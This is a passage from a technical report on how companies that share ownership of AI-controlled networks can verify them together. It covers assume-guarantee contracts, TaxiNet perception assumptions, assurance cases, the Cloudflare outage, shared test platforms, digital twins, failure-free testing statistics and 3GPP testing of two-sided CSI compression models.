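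Spare time can hide the same fault. If the video job had raised inference time only to 48 milliseconds, the loop would have finished in 98 milliseconds and every handover would have been on time, even though the assumption was false. A slightly larger job would have caused late handovers. Companies therefore need to check during operation that the assumptions hold, as well as monitoring results.

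### When two promises depend on each other

In a control loop, one part's output eventually affects its own input, so two parts may each rely on the other's guarantee. Suppose the vendor promises to deliver measurement reports within 20 milliseconds if the handover program sends no more than 500 instructions a second. The developer promises that the program will stay within that limit if the reports arrive on time, since late reports make it repeat its instructions.

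The composition rule doesn't establish that both promises hold. Each company's saturated guarantee is that it will keep its promise if the other company does. Both guarantees are true if both companies keep their promises, but also if neither does. The loop could start with late reports and too many instructions and stay that way, with each company able to point to the other's failure.

The reasoning becomes sound if it proceeds step by step through time. Both promises must hold at the start, and each company must show that its part will keep its promise at the next step if the other part has kept its promise so far. A first failure is then impossible, because both promises would have held until that step, so each part would have kept its promise at that step too. This argument works for promises that something bad never happens.

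Promises that something good will eventually happen need more care. If two programs each promise to release a shared channel once the other has released it, both can wait forever without breaking their promises. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) traces these methods from Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy's rules for promises that something bad will never happen to Kenneth McMillan's later rule for circular promises that something good eventually will.

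*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues, 2022) shows how circular reasoning can lead to a false conclusion about a communications network. The aim was to verify each router separately, using a description of the routes its neighbours could send. In the paper's example, the descriptions of two neighbouring routers include a high-priority route that never existed. The first router passes its check because it would prefer that route from its neighbour, and the neighbour passes because it could have received the route from the first router. A user would wrongly conclude that a destination was unreachable.

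They solved this by describing which routes each router may have at each moment. At time 0 neither router has received any route, so the false description fails immediately. If the user amends it to allow for an empty start, it fails one step later, when the real route arrives. They used this method to verify a simulated data-centre network of 2,000 routers in 2.37 minutes on a 96-core machine. A check of an 80-router network as a whole had not finished after two hours.

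A failed check also identifies the router whose configuration or description is wrong, which would be useful if different companies supplied the routers. However, someone has to write the descriptions, including the times by which routes should arrive. The method also cannot handle requirements that compare routes at two routers. Another way to avoid circularity is to verify the parts in order, so that each relies only on parts already verified. That doesn't work for a control loop, because no part can be verified first.

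### Contracts for neural networks

Neural networks are harder to check against a contract than routers, because they follow no written rules. Researchers have studied this problem in detail with TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways. TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. An ordinary program then uses these estimates to steer.

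Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, worked out what the rest of an aircraft's system needed from its neural network without analysing the network itself. They modelled the steering program and the aircraft's movement, and allowed the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. They counted the aircraft as unsafe if it went more than 8 metres from the centreline or turned more than 35 degrees away from it. A computer then worked backwards from these two outcomes and removed every sequence of estimates that could lead to either. The remaining sequences formed the weakest assumption, which is the minimum any neural network would have to satisfy to keep the aircraft safe.

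That assumption was much simpler than the system it came from. In the coarsest version, the model of the steering and movement had 99 states and the assumption had 7. In the finest, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. The assumption also allows wrong estimates that are harmless. In one situation, with the aircraft well to one side and turned at an angle, three of the nine possible estimates are safe, though two of those three are wrong.

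This approach suits divided ownership, because the company that builds the steering system can calculate the requirement and give it to the AI developer without seeing the neural network. Companies do sometimes withhold details of their networks. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing first gave TaxiNet to researchers at Berkeley without saying which images it had used for training. Boeing's main requirement in that study was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, so proof that it stays within 8 metres would not have been enough.

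Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove formally that the neural network meets the requirement, because the network is too complex and nobody can precisely model the camera and every change of light. They propose using the assumption as a specification for testing and as a monitor during operation. The monitor has access only to the network's estimates, not the aircraft's true position, so it has to be stricter than the full assumption. In their model, the network became almost certain to violate the monitor's rule as the aircraft travelled further. Such a monitor can keep the aircraft safe, but the system needs a safe fallback for when it triggers.

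A different approach is to allow for the neural network's mistakes by measuring how often it makes them. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes running TaxiNet on 11,108 images and using the results to model the whole steering loop. The network put the aircraft's position in the right category for 62 per cent of the images and its heading for 70 per cent. A check on the network's internal activity, designed to reject images on which the network was likely to be wrong, accepted 82.1 per cent of all the images. Among the accepted images, the network was right about position for 66 per cent and about heading for 76 per cent.

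Probabilities estimated from a sample of images may be wrong, so the researchers tried to calculate how uncertain their results were. The calculation did not finish within two hours for more than four steps of the loop. For a longer journey, the model can therefore give a probability of failure, but not how uncertain that probability is.

The images also have to match the conditions in which the system will operate. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet estimated heading correctly for 91.25 per cent of bright images and 53.87 per cent of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that an aircraft would stray too far during two 20-step stretches, if it had at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

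| Lighting | Worst-case probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark. If an AI developer reports one accuracy figure for a month of network traffic, that figure may not show a similar difference between quiet nights and rush hours.

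Watson and colleagues also give a rule for combining results. If the probability of failure is at most ε in one stretch and at most ε′ in the next, it is at most 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′) over both. With a limit of 3 per cent in each, the combined limit is 5.9 per cent. The rule applies only if the possible states at the end of one stretch satisfy the starting assumption of the next. A result for a bright stretch that assumes a start near the centreline cannot be used after a dark stretch that has left the aircraft near the edge. Companies that multiply their reliability figures can easily overlook this condition.

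Computers can increasingly derive contracts for conventional components. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) presents an automatic way to calculate contracts for systems described by logical rules, and proves that the result remains valid for every value of the variables the method removes. A vendor might use such a method to publish a contract that mentions only the signals at its interface, without revealing its internal design. The method does not cover neural networks. In a 2026 review of research on AI control of communications networks, Belter and Głąbowski found no unified way to assure several control loops that depend on the same changing network. The TaxiNet studies show that contracts can work for a single neural network with two outputs, but that is a much simpler system than a mobile network with dozens of models.

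### Modular assurance cases

Much of the evidence about a network, such as laboratory reports, records from live service, reviews of staff procedures and the results of the hazard analysis, will never be expressed as a mathematical contract. An assurance case organises such evidence into an argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence directly supports each one.

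In a modular assurance case, each party writes the argument for its own part and publishes its claims and the assumptions behind them. Others can use the claims without repeating the evidence. For the handover loop, the AI developer would argue that the model responds within 40 milliseconds, using its timing tests as evidence. The cloud company would argue that no customer can take the model's half of the processor, and would describe how its software enforces that limit.

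An integrator then has to argue for the joins between the parts, which requires several kinds of evidence:

- Every assumption needs a match, either another party's guarantee or a limit that the operator enforces.
- The matched statements have to mean the same thing. "Half the processor" is a false match if the developer tested on a newer chip than the one in the server.
- The parts must not affect each other in ways that none of the contracts mention, such as the opposed thresholds of the energy saver and load balancer that kept switching a cell off and on.
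- Tests of the assembled loop should agree with the prediction. If the loop takes 97 milliseconds when the contracts add up to 90, at least one claim or assumption is wrong.

An AI developer that won't show its training data to a competitor may be willing to show it to an independent assessor, who can then confirm the developer's claim. The integrator then has to trust the assessor instead of the developer. A modular case depends more on human judgement than a mathematical contract does. A computer can detect that 60 milliseconds exceeds 40, but only a knowledgeable reviewer would notice that two companies are referring to different chips.

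DNV recommends combining assurance cases, continuous monitoring and risk models that account for uncertainty, because a one-time assessment goes out of date when systems change often. That advice favours DNV's own business, but the video-analysis job supports it. The job made a correct argument false without changing the model, the base station or the transport network.

### An assumption nobody wrote down

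Contracts and assurance cases can match only stated assumptions. An outage at Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects internet traffic for many websites, shows what can happen when an assumption is unstated. The following account comes from the report Cloudflare (2025) published on the day of the outage, 18 November 2025.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a program. The model relies on a file that lists its "features", the traits of a request it uses to make the estimate. A database query regenerated this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare distributed it to every machine in its network. The proxies, programs that pass requests between visitors and websites, reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model was using about 60, so the limit seemed ample.

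At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions as part of a security improvement. The query asked for the columns of a particular table but did not specify which database to look in. Until then, it had received results only from the default database, and whoever wrote it had assumed that this would always be so. After the change, it also received the columns of underlying tables in a second database, and the file filled with duplicates. It exceeded the limit of 200, and the newer version of the proxy had no way to deal with the resulting error and crashed. (Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, which on its own would not take 60 features past 200, and the report doesn't explain the difference.)

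Visitors to many websites began seeing error pages at about 11:20. The older version of the proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also blocked real people. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working normally by 17:06.

No part had malfunctioned in the ordinary sense before the proxy crashed. The database returned accurate information under its new permissions, the query ran as written, and the machine-learning model had made no wrong prediction. In contract terms, the query depended on an unrecorded assumption about the database, so the engineers who changed the permissions had no statement to check their change against.

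The proxy's limit, by contrast, did exist in the code, but the proxy had no safe response to a file that exceeded it. A contract with only the guarantee "the proxy handles traffic if the file has at most 200 features" would have permitted the crash, because a contract's guarantee applies only when its assumption is true. The proxy needed a second guarantee for files over the limit, such as continuing with the last good file. Cloudflare engineers eventually restored service by installing an earlier version of the file by hand.

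Cloudflare made both the file and the proxy, so its engineers could examine the database, the query and the crashing code without asking another company for access, but the main disruption still lasted about three hours. The database engineers were updating their machines gradually, so good and bad files alternated at first and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. The team suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to fail at the same time.

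If one company had supplied the file and another the proxy, finding the cause would probably have taken longer, since neither could have seen both the query and the code that crashed. But separate companies might have been more careful about what passed between them. Cloudflare's first planned remedy was to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as user input, which suggests its engineers had trusted the file partly because it came from inside the company.

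## What can a shared test environment establish?

Unwritten assumptions usually come to light only when the parts of a network run together, not when companies compare their contracts on paper. NICT proposes a Verification Collaboration Platform where AI developers, operators, cloud companies and others would connect their systems and compare results under conditions they had all agreed on.

### NICT's proposed platform

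The platform would have four functional domains. "AI control decision" covers the models that control the network and keeps a record of how they reach decisions. "Observation, evaluation and verification" covers testing those models on virtual networks or some physical equipment, and measuring speed, delay and stability. "Execution and resource infrastructure" covers the networks, data centres, power and cooling where decisions take effect, and would link companies' existing test facilities. "Interoperability and competition design" covers the common interfaces and testing rules, which NICT expects standards bodies, public institutions or consortia to look after.

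The middle column below summarizes NICT's list of what each party would bring. The right column applies that list to the program that hands over calls on a moving train.

| Party | Contribution | In the train example |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Conditions under which its AI works, and how updates change performance | Answer times with different shares of the processor |
| Operator | Control policies, logs of decisions and failures, tests of fallback procedures | Records of dropped calls along the line |
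| Cloud company | Limits of its computers and their behaviour under combined loads | What happens when a video-analysis job starts |
| Phone maker | Limits on processing and response time | How quickly a phone reports its signal |
| Power company | Variations in supply | Hours when the server site may run short |
| Business customers | Conditions of use and the performance they need | The longest tolerable break in a call |
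| Security specialists | Attack scenarios | False signal reports |
| Public institutions | Legal requirements and criteria for verification | Rules on emergency calls |

Companies would not have to reveal how their AI works, because they would compare only what each system does under the common conditions. For example, a host could run the energy saver and load balancer that kept switching a cell off and on without knowing the threshold in either program. The host would find the fault only if the agreed conditions included the narrow range of loads that triggers it, and one company would still have to learn the other's threshold to repair it. At a meeting of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the test-equipment maker Viavi said that testers who cannot see inside a model have to optimise their choice of test cases (NTIA, *IORS Virtual Meeting, February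 25, 2026*, 2026).

NICT sets out three phases but gives no dates. In the first, operators would run AI alongside rule-based control in a few uses and collect comparative data, while the parties negotiated the test conditions. One suggested criterion of success is a measurable difference in control quality in at least three uses. In the second phase, several companies would compare their systems on the platform, and the results would begin to inform rules on responsibility. In the third, operators would give AI more autonomy as each extension passed its tests.

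There is no sign that anyone has started to build the platform. NICT called it a concept when it announced the white paper in March 2026, and NICT's AI promotion unit posted no further news between the English edition in May and late July. In October NICT announced a separate evaluation platform with two Japanese companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet. That platform checks generative AI with provocative questions, and the partners hope to have it running in the next fiscal year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

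NICT runs a general testbed that could provide part of a shared test environment. 永野 (2026), in *NICT総合テストベッドの今後の方向性*, counts 208 uses by 105 organisations in the five fiscal years to 2025, and describes a planned successor that would combine AI, computing and mobile networks. On the existing testbed, the operator KDDI, its research arm, the vendor NEC and NICT have already tried something close to the joint test in the white paper, building on research commissioned by Japan's communications ministry. NICT reports that they connected three separately developed AI systems, one for detecting faults, one for designing network services and one for allocating resources. Without human help, the connected systems detected a fault, redesigned the service to avoid it and found resources without disturbing existing services. The experiment showed that the systems can work together, but not how often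 they would fail.

### Laboratories that already exist

The best-known joint tests of radio equipment are the O-RAN Alliance's PlugFests. The alliance organises them, and operators, research institutions and approved Open Testing and Integration Centres host them. The autumn 2025 event had 64 participants in 19 laboratories (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2025), and the next had 31 in 9 (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026). The participants named for the later event include no power company and none of the large cloud companies. A PlugFest with those participants could not have tested NICT's example, in which an operator's AI and a cloud company's AI together overloaded an edge node.

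Some PlugFest tests combine programs that might conflict. In spring 2025, participants ran a traffic-steering xApp alongside an rApp and an xApp that switch cells on and off (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2025). At the same event, rApps produced energy savings of 25 to 30 per cent. An operator thinking of buying such programs would want to know whether they conflicted, but O-RAN ALLIANCE gives detailed results only to members and participants.

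Laboratories also repeat each other's tests to show that a result does not depend on where it was obtained. APOS's *O-RAN Global PlugFest Spring 2025* (2025) describes a test of a radio unit with an Nvidia base station in Singapore and a similar test in the Boston area. NTIA's *IORS 2024 interactive discussion notes* (2024) record a proposal to establish repeatability first and then divide the work, perhaps with the RIC in one laboratory and the radio unit in another. That would save effort but separate parts whose interaction needs testing.

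In a PlugFest, vendors choose their partners and test cases and rehearse for months. They had little of that control in the American 5G Challenges of 2022 and 2023, which the Department of Defense and NTIA sponsored. CableLabs, the cable industry's laboratory, was the neutral host. *Test Plans, Results, and Lessons Learned About Open RAN Integration* (Pinson, Poletti and colleagues, 2025) explains that the host paired vendors who had not planned to work together, gave them a few weeks and judged everyone on the same tests. Contestants received free laboratory time and competed for prizes.

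In the contests, several vendors got their equipment working together without having integrated it before. Teams spent much of their time on mismatched settings, such as two products that followed the same standard but used different options. Teams that shared information made much faster progress. The contests tested base-station parts rather than AI, but the mismatched options are the same kind of fault as an unstated assumption in a contract, and the teams found them by connecting the equipment.

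Britain's SONIC Labs, hosted by the innovation organisation Digital Catapult, has addressed AI more directly. At the NTIA meeting it argued that standards bodies still need to develop frameworks for validating AI in networks, and outlined one that runs from design through deployment to retirement. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, collects demonstrations and the results of the Build-a-thon contest. ITU's *Proof of concept* maps each demonstration to gaps in existing standards, use cases and ideas for network architecture. The mapping helps people who write standards, but it falls far short of verifying a product for service.

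Companies also arrange joint tests themselves. Between August and November 2026, the Japanese operator NTT, the equipment maker 1Finity and NEC tested recovery from a simulated disaster on a network of one million optical paths. According to Voice&Data's *NTT demonstrates automated recovery across 1 mn optical paths*, NTT wrote the interface specifications, 1Finity built the controller and NEC automated the repair procedures. The trial halved the staff work for the recovery tasks it covered. It took place in a controlled environment, and performance in a real disaster would depend on which alternative routes survived.

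Where the funding is known, much of it is public. Besides paying for the 5G Challenges, the US government supports a Viavi laboratory through its Public Wireless Supply Chain Innovation Fund, as VIAVI's *Open RAN Test and Optimization* advertises. Small vendors need such help. Pinson and colleagues report that many lack the staff and money for interoperability tests. Some evidence suggests that the investment has made integration faster. In Tomás (2026), *Open RAN’s AI era puts interoperability and testing in focus*, Mark Reudink of the research organisation Battelle says that the time needed to integrate active antenna units has fallen from months to weeks.

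### Digital twins as a test bed

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular real system, updated with data from that system. Engineers can test a risky change on one without dropping calls on the real network. The result is evidence about the real network only to the extent that the twin behaves like it, and researchers have begun to measure how the two differ.

*MIRAGE* (Saeizadeh, Feraudo and colleagues, 2026) compared a digital twin with a real 5G test network on one floor of a building at Northeastern University in Boston. Each of two phones was sent 50 megabits per second. For the phone in direct view of the antenna, the twin's average speed was within 1.45 per cent of the real one. For the phone behind a conference room, it was 36.5 per cent too low. The close match for the first phone is weaker evidence than it looks, because that phone was receiving nearly everything sent to it,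 so a twin with the wrong maximum speed could have matched just as well.

The researchers then used the twin to choose how much radio capacity each phone could have, to keep the first phone's speed below 25 megabits per second and the second's below 10. The first phone needed one change on the real network. The second needed four, because the twin's predicted speed hovered around the limit and kept restarting the search. The procedure reacted only when the predicted speed exceeded a limit, so the real speed could have exceeded it without triggering a correction.

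Comparing only averages can miss differences that matter more to a controller. *Calibrating the Digital Twin Channel* (2026) compares 2,000 simulated samples of a radio link with 2,000 laboratory measurements at 95 gigahertz, a higher frequency than today's phones use. The average delay spread, which is how far apart in time a signal's echoes arrive, was 23.8 nanoseconds in the simulation and 34.1 in the laboratory, but the standard deviation was 23.6 times larger in the laboratory. An AI controller tested on the simulated link would therefore have been tested 2,000 times in almost the same conditions.

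*Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) reports that a digital twin closely reproduced a real test network, even when phones were moving, and attributes the differences mainly to uncontrolled interference and different power levels. How closely a twin must match the real network depends on its intended use. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) recommends choosing a tolerance for each measure before collecting data, then running the same test on the twin and the real network at the same time. The tester also decides in advance which runs to exclude, so that no one can discard inconvenient results later.

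These comparisons used test networks. *CellTwin* (2026) describes a more demanding comparison, in which researchers ran an application on T-Mobile's live 5G network, repeated the run in emulation and measured the distance between the two sets of results. By contrast, Almohammedi and colleagues simulated both the "live" network and its twin from one model, and gave the twin a known error in the power of neighbouring cells. This method shows the effect of that error clearly, but it cannot reveal other kinds of error that the researchers did not think to add.

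Divided ownership limits digital twins as well. An operator's twin of its radio network would not have predicted that a cloud company was about to move work to the edge, unless the cloud company had supplied its scheduling program or an accurate imitation. As Belter and Głąbowski point out, a twin can estimate what will happen if the network takes an action, but even a correct estimate doesn't establish whether the network should be allowed to take it.

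### How much failure-free testing is enough?

A laboratory can find a common fault quickly, but showing that a fault is rare takes far longer. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value that would make such a clean run only 5 per cent likely:

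(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

The claim that at least 99.6 per cent of handover instructions take effect on time allows a failure rate, p, of 0.4 per cent, so about 750 on-time instructions in a row would be enough if the trials were independent. At ten a second, a tester could collect them in 75 seconds, but they might all come from one train on one quiet afternoon. Results from the same conditions are far weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials.

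For a system that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Showing fewer than one failure per 100,000 hours therefore takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years of running one system. If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. The target is reasonable, since an operator with 10,000 systems that only just met it would still have a failure every ten hours on average.

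Testing a hundred copies in parallel would accumulate 300,000 hours in 125 days. The copies run the same software, though, so if a fault appears only on New Year's Eve, a hundred copies running from March to July will all miss it. More hours would not have helped Cloudflare before its outage either, because the database query worked until engineers changed the permissions. Updates may also make some of the hours irrelevant, because they apply only to the version tested.

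Running more copies of a digital twin can take a lot of computing power. Saeizadeh and colleagues processed simulated radio signals in real time on an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre processor. With one cell on the processor, all five completed runs met their criteria for timing and traffic. With two cells, four of five runs met them, and with four cells, none did. The researchers state that their tests do not establish reliability against rare failures.

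**Accelerated testing** means running a simulation faster than real time or putting the system under unusual stress. A faster simulation helps if it keeps the details that cause failures, but simulators often gain speed by leaving out the processing of radio signals. Stress can expose overload faults, but engineers need to know how the failure rate changes with load before they can work out how many hours of normal operation an hour of stress represents. More stress can also hide a fault. The energy saver and load balancer stop clashing once the combined load passes 95 per cent, so a tester who raised it to 100 would miss the clash.

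**Deliberate search** is the most efficient way to find failures. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, it found xApp conflicts far more often than random sampling did. Such a search does not give a failure rate, since it picks conditions because they are dangerous and not because they are common. To estimate a rate, testers have to weight each condition by how often it occurs:

overall failure probability = sum of (probability of condition × probability of failure in that condition)

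Suppose a dangerous range of loads occurs in 2 per cent of hours, and the programs pass 300 independent one-hour tests in that range. The upper limit on the failure probability within the range is 1 per cent, so the range adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the overall hourly failure probability. Only the operator is likely to know how often the range occurs, and adding up the contributions from each listed condition leaves out any condition that nobody listed.

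Testers can also divide a rare failure into two more common events. Suppose the network fails only if the AI makes a dangerous decision and the fallback, a switch to simpler control, does not work. Running for 300 hours without a dangerous decision would put an upper limit of one per 100 hours on such decisions, and 3,000 successful trials of the fallback would put a limit of one in 1,000 on its failures. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one network failure per 100,000 hours, after weeks of testing instead of decades. The confidence falls to about 90 per cent because both limits have to be right. More importantly, the testers must trigger the fallback in the conditions that make the AI go wrong. If an overloaded server slows down both the AI and the fallback, the multiplication is invalid.

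### Can competitors test honestly together?

A company that expects customers and rivals to see the results has a reason to withhold its hardest test cases. PlugFests allow this because vendors choose what to test. A host can reduce the problem by setting the pairings and tests itself, as CableLabs did, and by searching for dangerous conditions without relying on the vendors' suggestions.

Operators' records of real outages are harder to replace. NICT argues that everyone would gain from learning which assumptions had failed elsewhere. But most of that gain goes to other companies, while the operator that shares the record bears the embarrassment, so operators may volunteer few records.

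Developers who know the agreed test conditions, such as the exact traffic pattern, can tune a model to them without making it better on a live network. NICT's solution is for the parties to keep updating the conditions, but frequent changes make results hard to compare from year to year. A reasonable compromise is to publish the range of conditions, which developers need anyway to know what they must support, and keep the particular test cases secret. The host could draw new cases at random from that range each time and keep a few old ones for comparison.

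The hardest objection to answer is that a neutral host may have no authority. NICT wants participants to agree on the test conditions. This protects them from a host that favours one vendor, but it may also let a company block a test it expects to fail. A host also can't keep a failed product off the market. NICT hopes companies will join because they would share costs, find the causes of failures faster and have stronger evidence to take to standards bodies.

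Those incentives may be weak for the largest vendors. Dell'Oro Group's *Open RAN, Cloud RAN, and Multi-vendor RAN Set to Follow Diverging Paths* (2026) predicts that most networks will continue to use the same supplier for radios and baseband units, which process the radio signals. Such a supplier can test the two together in its own laboratory.

Operators could give the host some authority by refusing to buy programs that had not passed its tests. This would work best on small developers that need the sale. An operator has much less influence over a power company, or over a cloud company with thousands of other customers, and these are the parties missing from the PlugFests.

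## How do phone and network makers test an AI model that is split between them?

The mobile industry already has tests that can keep a failed product off the market, which a neutral laboratory may be unable to do. 3GPP, the international partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, does not consider a new radio feature complete until it has defined requirements and test cases for it. Nokia's *Robust conformance testing framework is a must for AI-native cellular systems* explains that manufacturers must pass tests based on those specifications before they release a phone.

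Since at least early 2024, the 3GPP working group RAN4, which sets performance requirements for radio equipment, has been working out how to test a two-sided model. This is an AI model with one half in the phone and the other in the base station. Different companies usually make the two halves, and neither is useful alone. RAN4's public meeting papers show in unusual detail how rival companies have tried to divide the verification of one AI function.

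### Compressing a description of the radio channel

In beamforming, a base station sends a signal from several antennas at once, adjusted so that the waves reinforce each other at the phone. To choose the adjustments, the base station needs to know the channel, meaning how the signal changes on its way to the phone. Many networks send and receive on different frequencies, so the base station can't work this out from the phone's transmissions, and the phone has to measure the channel and report back.

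The full report is large. *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (Korpi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test system with eight antennas whose full report took 71,680 bits every 10 milliseconds, or about 7 megabits per second. Today's phones shorten the report with a codebook, a standard set of numbered patterns. The phone picks the closest match and sends its number. Every base station has the same codebook, so any of them can read the message. The simpler version of the codebook is called Type I, and a more detailed one is called eType II.

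In the AI version, a neural network in the phone, called the encoder, turns each part of the report into 64 numbers and rounds each number to one of four values, so each part takes 128 bits. A second neural network in the base station, called the decoder, rebuilds the antenna settings from those bits. The whole report has 20 parts and takes 2,560 bits, one twenty-eighth of its original size.

Engineers measure the accuracy of the rebuilt settings with a similarity score, which 3GPP calls SGCS. If v is the original list of antenna settings and w is the rebuilt one, then

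similarity = |v · w|² / (|v|² × |w|²)

The score is 1 when the two lists match except in overall scale and 0 when they have nothing in common. In the simplest case, with a single path between the base station and the phone, a score of 0.8 means the phone receives 80 per cent of the power it would get with perfect settings.

Nobody writes down what the 128 bits mean, because the encoder and decoder learn a shared code during training. Two equally good encoders may send different bits for the same channel, so a tester who has only the phone can't judge whether its messages are accurate. The tester also needs a decoder, but then a low score could be due to either the encoder or the decoder.

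The easiest way to get a matching pair is to train both halves together, but then one company has to see the other's model. Korpi and colleagues, at Nokia and the chip designer Qualcomm, avoided this. Qualcomm trained a complete pair, kept both halves to itself, and sent Nokia a large set of examples, each containing a channel description and the numbers Qualcomm's encoder had produced for it. Nokia trained its own decoder on these examples. The average similarity score for Qualcomm's encoder with Nokia's decoder was 0.820, against 0.823 for Qualcomm's own pair.

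A single Nokia decoder also worked with two encoders because each message included a number identifying the encoder. It scored 0.816 with the same encoder as before. But Qualcomm made both encoders, so the experiment does not show that one decoder can serve phones from competing makers.

### Who supplies the decoder for the test?

To test a phone, a laboratory connects it to equipment that imitates a base station, and that equipment needs a decoder. 3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025), an August draft for the group's technical report, compares four possible suppliers of the decoder. It leaves blank the row on how closely each decoder would resemble those in real networks, as well as the secrecy entries for the first two suppliers, but the likely answers can be inferred from who builds the decoder.

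| Supplier of the test decoder | What the phone maker knows about it | Resemblance to real networks | Main costs | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone maker | Everything | Weak, since no network need use it | Little work on the standard, but test equipment may have to hold many decoders | The phone maker has to hand over a decoder matched to its encoder |
| Network vendor | Anything from nothing to everything, depending on what the companies agree | Strong for that vendor's networks | Little work on the standard, but the most complicated testing | The vendor has to hand over its decoder |
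| The standard | Everything | Depends on how many vendors use something similar | The most work on the standard, then simple testing | No problem once 3GPP has published it |
| Test-equipment maker | What the standard specifies | Depends on how many vendors use something similar | Much work on the standard, and the equipment maker has to train the decoder | No problem once 3GPP has published the specification |

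A phone maker that supplies its own decoder for the test can show that its encoder keeps the necessary information. But the operator needs to know whether anyone else can read the messages, which this test doesn't show.

Testing with a network vendor's decoder would answer that question for that vendor. But phones move between networks, so each model might need testing against every vendor's decoder. A good phone could also fail because of a weak decoder, and 3GPP notes that someone would have to check that the decoder was good enough to prevent this. Samsung and Huawei make both phones and network equipment, so they would supply part of the test for their competitors' phones.

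Specifying one decoder in the standard treats all phone makers alike, but it lets them tune their encoders to that decoder. Nokia's delegates to 3GPP warn that a test decoder may make even a good encoder fail, and that testing with oversimplified or known models may not reflect performance in real networks.

Tuning is harder if each test-equipment maker trains its own decoder, because the phone maker knows only the published specification. But the same phone could then pass on one brand of equipment and fail on another, so RAN4 required a limit on the variation between brands before it would accept this option.

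### What happened when the companies shared models

To test whether the last two options were feasible, RAN4 had companies exchange models and data. Each company first simulated a dense city with base stations 200 metres apart and used the results to train an encoder and decoder of an agreed design. The group then chose three of the decoders, with low, medium and high similarity scores, and froze them to prevent further training. Each company trained a new encoder to work with the frozen decoders.

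The encoders worked, but their scores varied by as much as 30 to 50 per cent depending on whose data the companies had used for training and testing, even though all the companies had followed the same written simulation assumptions. This is the same kind of problem as the mismatched options in the American 5G Challenges.

The group then combined data from MediaTek, Ericsson, Vivo, Oppo and Nokia into a mixed dataset and trained new decoders on it. The draft gives these results for encoders trained to work with a frozen decoder:

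| Data for training the encoder | Data for testing | Variation from the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Mixed | −2% to +1.4% |
| Company's own | Mixed | About ±4% |
| Company's own | Company's own | −40% to +13% |

Outliers account for much of the last range. Even so, the results suggest that sharing the test data matters more than sharing the training data. A phone maker could train on its own data and still get a comparable score, as long as every company used the same test data.

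For the option in which equipment makers train their own decoders, the group froze an encoder instead. Each company trained a decoder to match it, then trained a new encoder to match that decoder. When every step used the mixed dataset, scores stayed within about 1.5 per cent of the average, and every company's encoder worked with every other company's decoder.

However, all these decoders had the same structure, and RAN4 didn't investigate what would happen if equipment makers chose their own structures. It concluded that the option can work if the standard fully specifies the structure and everyone uses the same dataset. That leaves the equipment maker little to decide, so the option is much closer to a standard decoder than it first appears.

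The study measured how closely the companies' scores agreed and deliberately ignored how high they were, so it doesn't show that the compression was good. It also found that a test decoder can favour some phone designs. With a frozen decoder from Samsung, many companies found that the simplest type of encoder lost accuracy, while simplified versions of two more advanced types mostly did not. A cheap phone might therefore fail a test because of the decoder RAN4 chose. Training the decoder to work with several types of encoder reduced the loss in most companies' results, but the group was unsure how much this helped overall.

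### From four options to a reference model

In June 2025, 3GPP approved work on a specification for Release 20, its next package of specifications, according to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025). A draft of 3GPP's *Status Report to TSG* (2025) for the September plenary lists the preceding study as complete.

RAN4 has since developed the option of specifying a decoder in the standard. 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026) lists a fully specified reference model among the aims of Release 20. It also lists two ways for a network vendor to help phone makers match its own decoder. The vendor could send them either the parameters of a suitable encoder or a dataset for training one. The specification would include a procedure for checking that a phone's encoder and a base station's decoder match.

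These aims originally depended on further feasibility checks. The plenary dropped the checks and decided to go ahead with both the reference model and the exchanges, according to 3GPP's *(DRAFT) Reply LS on specification of dataset and model parameters exchange* (2024). The exchanges would take place outside the radio link. (The letter's date appears to be a leftover, since it lists the next meeting as March 2026.)

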